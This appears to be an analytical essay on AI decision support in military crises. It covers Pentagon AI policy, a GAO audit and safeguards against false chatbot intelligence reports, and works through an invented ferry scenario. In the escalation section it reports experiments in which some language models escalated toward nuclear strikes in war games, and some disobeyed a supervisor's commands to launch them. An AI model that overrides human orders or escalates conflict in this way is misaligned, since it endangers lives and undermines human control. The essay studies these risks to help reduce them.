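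In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a wider promise in 2022, to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The word "informing" suggests that this promise also covers analysis. But a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI summary would still keep both promises if people had passed the summary along. The US-China statement also has no means of verification, and Biden has left office. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reports that James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, was still calling for such a dialogue in November 2026.

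Weapons reviews under the law of war might also cover these systems. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems that advise on going to war should arguably go through the same review, but they see no conclusive way to do it because nobody can fully determine in advance how the systems will behave. The review is also poorly suited to the danger of accidental escalation, because a reviewer could find the labelling software on the strait lawful without asking what the navy does with its labels.

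### The Pentagon's strategy for speed

American policy on the everyday use of AI changed sharply in January 2026. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy memorandum to accelerate "military AI dominance". Hindustan Times reports that one aim was to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every level of classification.

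The strategy affects what the organisation rewards. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the strategy's instruction to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". If superiors count how many people use a tool, a manager has a strong reason to increase that number. The manager has much less reason to slow down false reports unless someone counts those too.

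The memorandum also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. In a speech, Hegseth said that barriers to data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation now count as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some of these barriers surely should go. But if the Pentagon writes its own rule requiring checks and the rule delays a new tool, the board can waive it. A rule passed by Congress would be safer because the board could not waive it.

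*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ, quotes Hegseth defending the policy on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That could be true of many programmes if a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is much less convincing for intelligence reports, because receiving a false report sooner does not help a commander.

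The strategy also requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This removed a limit set from outside the Pentagon. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Those safeguards, however, would not have stopped an analyst from asking a chatbot about a cargo.

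Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, with no common rule for checking the output. The Pentagon's rules for software show that such a rule can be written. Guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The code must go through the same or similarly rigorous review and testing as code that people write, a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models they used. A programmer who uses AI to change a safety-critical function therefore has clearer instructions than an analyst who uses it to report a nuclear shipment. Code is easier to check than a claim about a shipment because reviewers can run it,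 but the requirement to record which model was used could easily apply to both.

The US government has had a rule of this kind for intelligence. In October 2024, a framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 required intelligence reports based solely on AI output to carry a warning that made this clear to readers. The rule had a gap, because an analyst could add one sentence and claim that the report no longer rested solely on AI. Still, it required analysts to disclose part of the provenance that the report on the Chinese ship left out. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum. Gulf News reports that the three senators who demanded an inquiry into the ship incident criticised the revocation in their letter.

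### What the auditors found

The Pentagon has principles for what it calls Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how they developed. Ethical principles came in 2020, six "tenets" in 2021 and a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were incomplete. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets are "a memo", not a department instruction.

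GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use. Six had identified risks in operating the system and four had not. Those last four may be more worrying, since a team that has found no risks in a military AI tool may not have looked for them. But Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage, so some respondents may not have been able to answer yet.

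Ten projects are under 3% of the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warned that the sample cannot show how common the problems are. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the new strategy and the false report about the Chinese ship. It shows that practice was already uneven when the push for speed began, but it can't measure the effect of that push.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten organisations surveyed included Special Operations Command, whose Pacific branch was the source of the ship report. According to a Marine Corps response, the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where intelligence analysts handle secret sources.

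The office that should help with such gaps had only three of its ten posts filled in February, and was unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured it. The council that brings the services together to discuss Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so GAO conducted its survey almost entirely during that pause. Officials from four organisations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period.

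The department has also moved the chief AI officer, who oversees this work, down a level. Since August 2025, the officer has reported to the undersecretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary of defense. Hegseth put a team for removing barriers in the same office. One official can now settle disputes between speed and caution quickly, which is sometimes useful, but the people who argue for caution no longer have direct access to someone outside the dispute.

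GAO recommended that the council get a charter and that the department address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Both steps would help, but neither would establish how an analyst should verify a chatbot's answer. A bipartisan Senate bill from October apparently would not either. It would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*), but the analyst's mistake happened on the government's side.

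### The people between developer and commander

Müller and colleagues use the term "integrators" for the people who have to connect a finished AI tool to a working headquarters. They include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and specialists in display design. They have to make sure that developers know how officers will use the tool and that officers understand what it shows them. On the strait, an integrator would have decided whether the screen showed "military" or "military, wrong for one civilian aircraft in 200".

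In 2025, senior American officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a public messaging app, that mistakenly included a journalist. A phone had saved the journalist's number under an official's name after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked and nobody hacked anything. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have spotted the danger of using a phone that updates its own address book. They are probably right, but the officials should not have been using the app for this, and integrators can't help people who bypass them.

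Integrating software that advises on war is harder than integrating an encryption tool. A navy that encrypts its messages knows what it wants, and may discover a failure when the enemy acts on the messages. If a government strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparations for an attack, it may never learn whether the attack was coming. There are also few past decisions to go to war on which to train the software, and each usually involves a new opponent.

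Users can make the work harder by asking for simplicity. In a 2003 US military trial of planning software, officers wanted one simple way to enter their plans and avoided the richer method the tool offered. An integrator who gives busy commanders the single word they ask for will please them, but the screen will no longer show the error rate.

Integrators often lack the power to insist, because the users of a tool for decisions about war are ministers and generals, who can overrule an integrator or dismiss one who works as an outside consultant. Müller and colleagues warn that this imbalance can lead people who see a problem not to raise it. Such tools also have only a handful of users, so the usual method of testing two versions of a display on many people hardly works.

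This research argues from examples and does not measure how much good integrators do. It also defines integrators so broadly that almost any success or failure with a new technology would fit. It counts the engineers who first made it possible to land aircraft on ships, and it attributes the Japanese navy's reuse of codewords before the Battle of Midway to poor integration. It is right, however, on the narrower point that somebody decides how a tool's output enters a chain of command, and that public debate focuses much more on the people who build or use the tool.

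The same neglect makes it hard to say who should answer for a failure. People commonly blame accidents on either "design faults" or "user error", as Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht note in a 2025 draft of the article. An inquiry into Thursday's events would hear, correctly, that the developer had delivered software with exactly the promised error rate, that the integrator had designed the display the officers wanted, and that the navy had written its alert procedure before the software existed. The commander would add, also correctly, that the report contained no mention of software.

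Military law and custom hold commanders responsible for their orders, and there are good reasons to keep that rule. But it works badly as a way to prevent accidents here, because the commander knew less about the label than anyone else involved. It would make more sense to divide the duties in advance. The developer would answer for the accuracy of the stated error rate, the integrator for getting it to everyone who relies on the label, and a named senior officer for deciding which procedures a label may trigger. The commander would then answer for how he or she acted on a label whose error rate had been accurately reported.

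The Pentagon has struggled for years with a simpler version of this task, defining who does what in its own AI work. In 2024 the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the roles of its chief AI office were not clearly defined to the people who had to work with it. At a hearing in May 2025, Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". GAO had already recommended that the department define each organisation's role, and that recommendation was still open in May 2026.

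## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how good is the evidence?

Safeguards can stop a false report in the software, at the analyst's desk, at headquarters or in talks between governments. An invented example makes them easier to compare. During a dispute over an island, an analyst asks a chatbot what the neighbouring country's car ferry is doing. The chatbot finds the ferry's real timetable and, in a shared archive, a file from last year's war game, in which the same ferry carried marines. Someone had copied the file without its heading, "EXERCISE". The chatbot answers that the ferry is carrying 400 marines and will reach the island in three hours. Under a standing procedure, the navy must stop any ship taking troops there.

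### In the tool

The simplest change is to show the analyst where an answer came from. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot, whose right and wrong answers the researchers had prepared in advance. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them rely more on its right answers and less on its wrong ones.

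This is good evidence for showing sources, but a source helps only someone who opens it, and participants in an earlier experiment cited in the study rarely clicked on the links. In the strait example, opening the link would take a minute and lead to a file that looks like genuine intelligence. An analyst who noticed that the file was dated last year would catch the error, but missing the date would probably make them more confident in the claim.

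Software can also show how uncertain its outputs are, as Hoffman and Kim recommend in their brief for CSET. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues report that some ways of expressing a language model's uncertainty help people rely on it appropriately and others do not. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises an expert panel in The Hague where one engineer described efforts to make software flag the conditions in which it may be less reliable. Another panellist warned that users may not have time to read long explanations. A flag would probably not help with the ferry, because nothing in the files contradicts the marines.

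People also learn to ignore warnings. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts for inattentive drivers. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could easily ignore the update's instructions, and that the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

### Making a language model less inclined to escalate

Staff may also ask a chatbot what to do about the ferry. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether simple changes by the user make such advice less aggressive. They reused Rivera and colleagues' crisis game, in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days and picks from 27 kinds of action, scored from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected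 it to be hard to restrain. They ran the game ten times with each change, always starting from a neutral situation.

The first change was to the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always chooses the most likely next word. The other changes each added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One addition was a summary of research on escalation. Two others were instructions for the model to write private notes before acting, one about balancing its goals against the risks and the other about ways to de-escalate.

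| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Notes on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any change, the model took about six nuclear actions across the ten runs. With the notes on de-escalation it took none.

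These are large effects for almost no money or time. Elbaum and Panter's results don't quite support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The score measures how aggressive the actions were, not how sensible, and the researchers acknowledge that the game did not measure whether countries achieved their goals. A model that has to write about de-escalation will tend to de-escalate even when the threat is real, such as a ferry full of marines. Escalation also continued to build up, and on the last day the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation notes and 11.1 without them.

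It is also uncertain whether the changes work on larger models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Adding 50 words is unlikely to restrain a model that can disregard a direct order. In the Stanford crisis game, adding a list of priorities that included avoiding escalation made some models less restrained.

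A low temperature can also mislead users, because a model that gives the same answer five times in a row looks certain, although the setting alone may explain the repetition. None of these changes would correct the claim about the marines. At best, they would lead the chatbot to suggest hailing the ferry by radio before boarding it.

The choice of model also affects the risk. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts run with three models. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A headquarters can run similar tests before buying a model. But GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline shows that a test can easily miss conditions that affect how a model acts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also argues that no existing method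 can verify whether a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### In the analyst's work

An analyst could write down a judgement before seeing the machine's. Writing "Ferry on its normal run, probably cars and passengers" takes a minute, and the analyst would then have to explain any later claim that the ferry carried 400 marines. In the experiments with aircraft pictures, everyone answered before receiving advice. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments can't show whether this order helps. The safeguard would fail if a hurried analyst typed anything just to reach the next screen. It could also encourage algorithm aversion, because people may defend a wrong first guess once they have put it in writing.

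Training is the most common recommendation. Probasco and colleagues want operators to start with study and practice in safe conditions, and want those who support lethal operations to pass an exam. Commanders would then recertify whole units often, because the conditions in which units use the software keep changing. The evidence for training is indirect, since knowledge of AI did not explain the West Point cadets' better results. A course on one tool's typical errors seems more promising than a general course on AI, because an analyst who has seen a chatbot mix up exercise files and real reports knows to look for that error. But such a course goes out of date whenever the software changes, and armed forces would have to pay for it again.

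Marking would deal with the ferry report more directly. A heading at the top of a document is lost when someone copies a single paragraph. Durable provenance attaches the mark to each claim, so the file number, the word "exercise" and the name of the chatbot stay attached to "400 marines" in every summary. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recommends this for the boundary between exercises and operations, and says no system should silently promote a product that has lost its exercise origin into verified reporting. The file in the archive has no mark, so the result depends on how the system treats unmarked claims. Treating them as unverified would stop the navy from acting on the report yet, while treating them as real would make the marking system worse than having none.

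The article doesn't test this idea, and the false report on the Chinese ship is only suggestive evidence for it. According to The Maritime Executive, officials discovered both that AI had been used and that the cargo had been misidentified, but it isn't clear whether the first discovery led to the second. Marking also works only if every program in the chain preserves the marks, and they are lost when someone passes the information on by phone. A common standard would also limit some freedom. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, analysts and officials see opportunities for innovation as well as risks in the lack of common guidelines.

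Marks can also become too common to be useful. If 95 of every 100 reports are marked "AI-assisted", readers will stop noticing the mark. A mark used only for claims that no person has traced to a source would be rarer and more informative.

### In the organisation

Before the navy stops the ferry, a patrol aircraft with a camera could check it in about 40 minutes. Independent confirmation of this kind has the best record in real crises. Officers at NORAD used it in 1979 when they called the radar stations directly. Nobody has tested it in a controlled experiment with real commanders, and it fails if the second source is out of service, as some radars were during the Cuban missile crisis. A procedure therefore has to state what happens when no confirmation is available.

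The second source must also be independent of the first. Another agency might report the marines an hour later, after its analysts used a different company's chatbot to search the same archive. Its report would add no evidence, as in the earlier calculation of false confirmation.

Different chatbots can make the same mistake even without a shared archive. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so they may be worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

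A majority vote among AI models does not remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

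Asking a model to check its own work is an even weaker safeguard. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them, and were more likely to accept their own. None of these tests involved military intelligence, but there is no obvious reason to expect models' errors to be more independent there.

A right to delay gives people time to use a better source. The ferry is three hours away and the navy needs one hour to intercept it, so the commander can wait two hours and still have time to act. The aircraft needs less than half that time. A procedure could require staff to work out the latest time to decide and let the commander wait until then without giving a reason. At the panel in The Hague, Neil Davison of the ICRC went further and asked whether the law of war sets a speed limit, since it requires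 human judgement (Woodcock).

Delay is dangerous when an attack is real and fast, and a rival who knows about the rule can try to act before the wait is over. An armed force can limit this danger by allowing fast action only in cases that need it. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a US Navy defensive gun whose automatic firing mode crews may enable only under strict conditions. They recommend similar rules for decision support but have not tested them. A right to delay also achieves nothing if the commander only rereads the same two reports during the two hours.

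Incident reporting works more slowly. Probasco and colleagues propose that each unit appoint a Responsible AI officer to record errors, as safety officers already do for accidents, and that the military keep the records in one searchable place. If someone had reported an earlier mix-up with exercise files, the archive's managers might have fixed the problem before Friday. The Chinese ship report was reportedly not an isolated case, so there were probably earlier errors to record. The proposal requires staff, and KJZZ notes that officials on Pentagon AI projects have asked for more access to people who know the department's guidelines. It would fail if analysts expected punishment for admitting mistakes, or if secrecy kept the records from people who could use them.

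Exercises can show whether these safeguards work. Eurasia Review suggests deliberately removing an exercise label, replaying an old briefing, inserting contradictory reports and sending a simulated order towards a real system. The organisers would then measure what the software blocked, what reached a person and how quickly staff regained control. CSET's recommendations on training and certification don't include planting false outputs, but could easily be extended to do so. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of harmless bags to keep screeners alert.

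Planted errors might also counteract the complacency that a very accurate tool creates. An exercise needs many of them to estimate precisely how often staff catch errors. If staff catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. People may also be more suspicious in an exercise than during normal work. Planting errors during normal work would avoid that problem, but one could go uncaught and be treated as real, much as the test data was in 1979.

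### Between states

If the navy stops the ferry anyway, what happens next depends on the neighbour's response. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft it was sending were only going to investigate. The navy's government could use a similar line to explain why a warship is approaching the ferry. The line would be less useful for finding out whether the marines are on board, because the neighbour would deny it either way.

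A hotline costs little, but it helps only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Agreements on incidents at sea settle in advance how ships and aircraft should behave. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and provides for warning signals and regular meetings where naval officers discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer afterwards, but relations between the two governments were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed. It did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Such rules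 are better suited to preventing accidental escalation than deliberate confrontation, but they do not cover the reports that lead navies to send ships in the first place.

Governments can also notify each other of what they are doing, but the notice has to reach the people who monitor the warning systems. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a research rocket. The message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin.

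Hoffman and Kim recommend that the United States explain which safeguards it applies to AI decision support and encourage China to take similar precautions (CSET). Probasco and colleagues add that if states routinely reported AI incidents, a government could more easily explain a failure that looked aggressive. The small CSIS games slightly support this openness, because informed players preferred limited strikes. The survey of American experts is evidence against it, because they judged accidents involving AI more harshly. A government may also refuse to reveal how it uses AI for fear that a rival will learn how to deceive it.

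### The ferry report, check by check

The table applies the measures to the ferry report and then to the harder case, in which a second agency repeats the claim from the same file.

| Safeguard | The first report | With a second report from the same file | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickable sources | Caught if the analyst notices the old date | Fails if the reader only counts sources | Tested with people, on general questions |
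| Prompts and temperature | Not caught, though the advice may be milder | No difference | Tested on one model, without people |
| Own judgement first | May prompt a question about the marines | Weaker, since two reports outvote one analyst | Used in experiments but not compared |
| Training on typical errors | Caught if the course covered exercise files | Works if staff ask where both reports came from | Indirect |
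| Provenance marks | Caught if a missing mark means "unverified" | Works, because both reports show one file number | Recommended only |
| Another chatbot | Probably not caught | Fails and adds false confidence | Tests on models show shared errors |
| Patrol aircraft | Caught | Works | Real crises, no controlled test |
| Right to delay | Not caught, but leaves time for the aircraft | Fails if staff only reread the reports | Recommended only |
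| Incident reports and planted errors | Caught only if they led to an earlier repair | Same | Recommended only |
| Hotline | Not caught, but can explain the interception | Same | Real crises, mixed record |

Adding checks helps much less when they share a source. Suppose that each of three checks misses 30% of false reports. If the checks are independent, all three miss a given false report 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they all search the same archive, they may all miss it nearly 30% of the time, while the commander still sees three approvals. File numbers would let the commander notice the shared source before the aircraft takes off, and they cost far less than a second aircraft. But someone still has to look at the ferry to find out whether there are marines on board, because file numbers only show where the reports came from.
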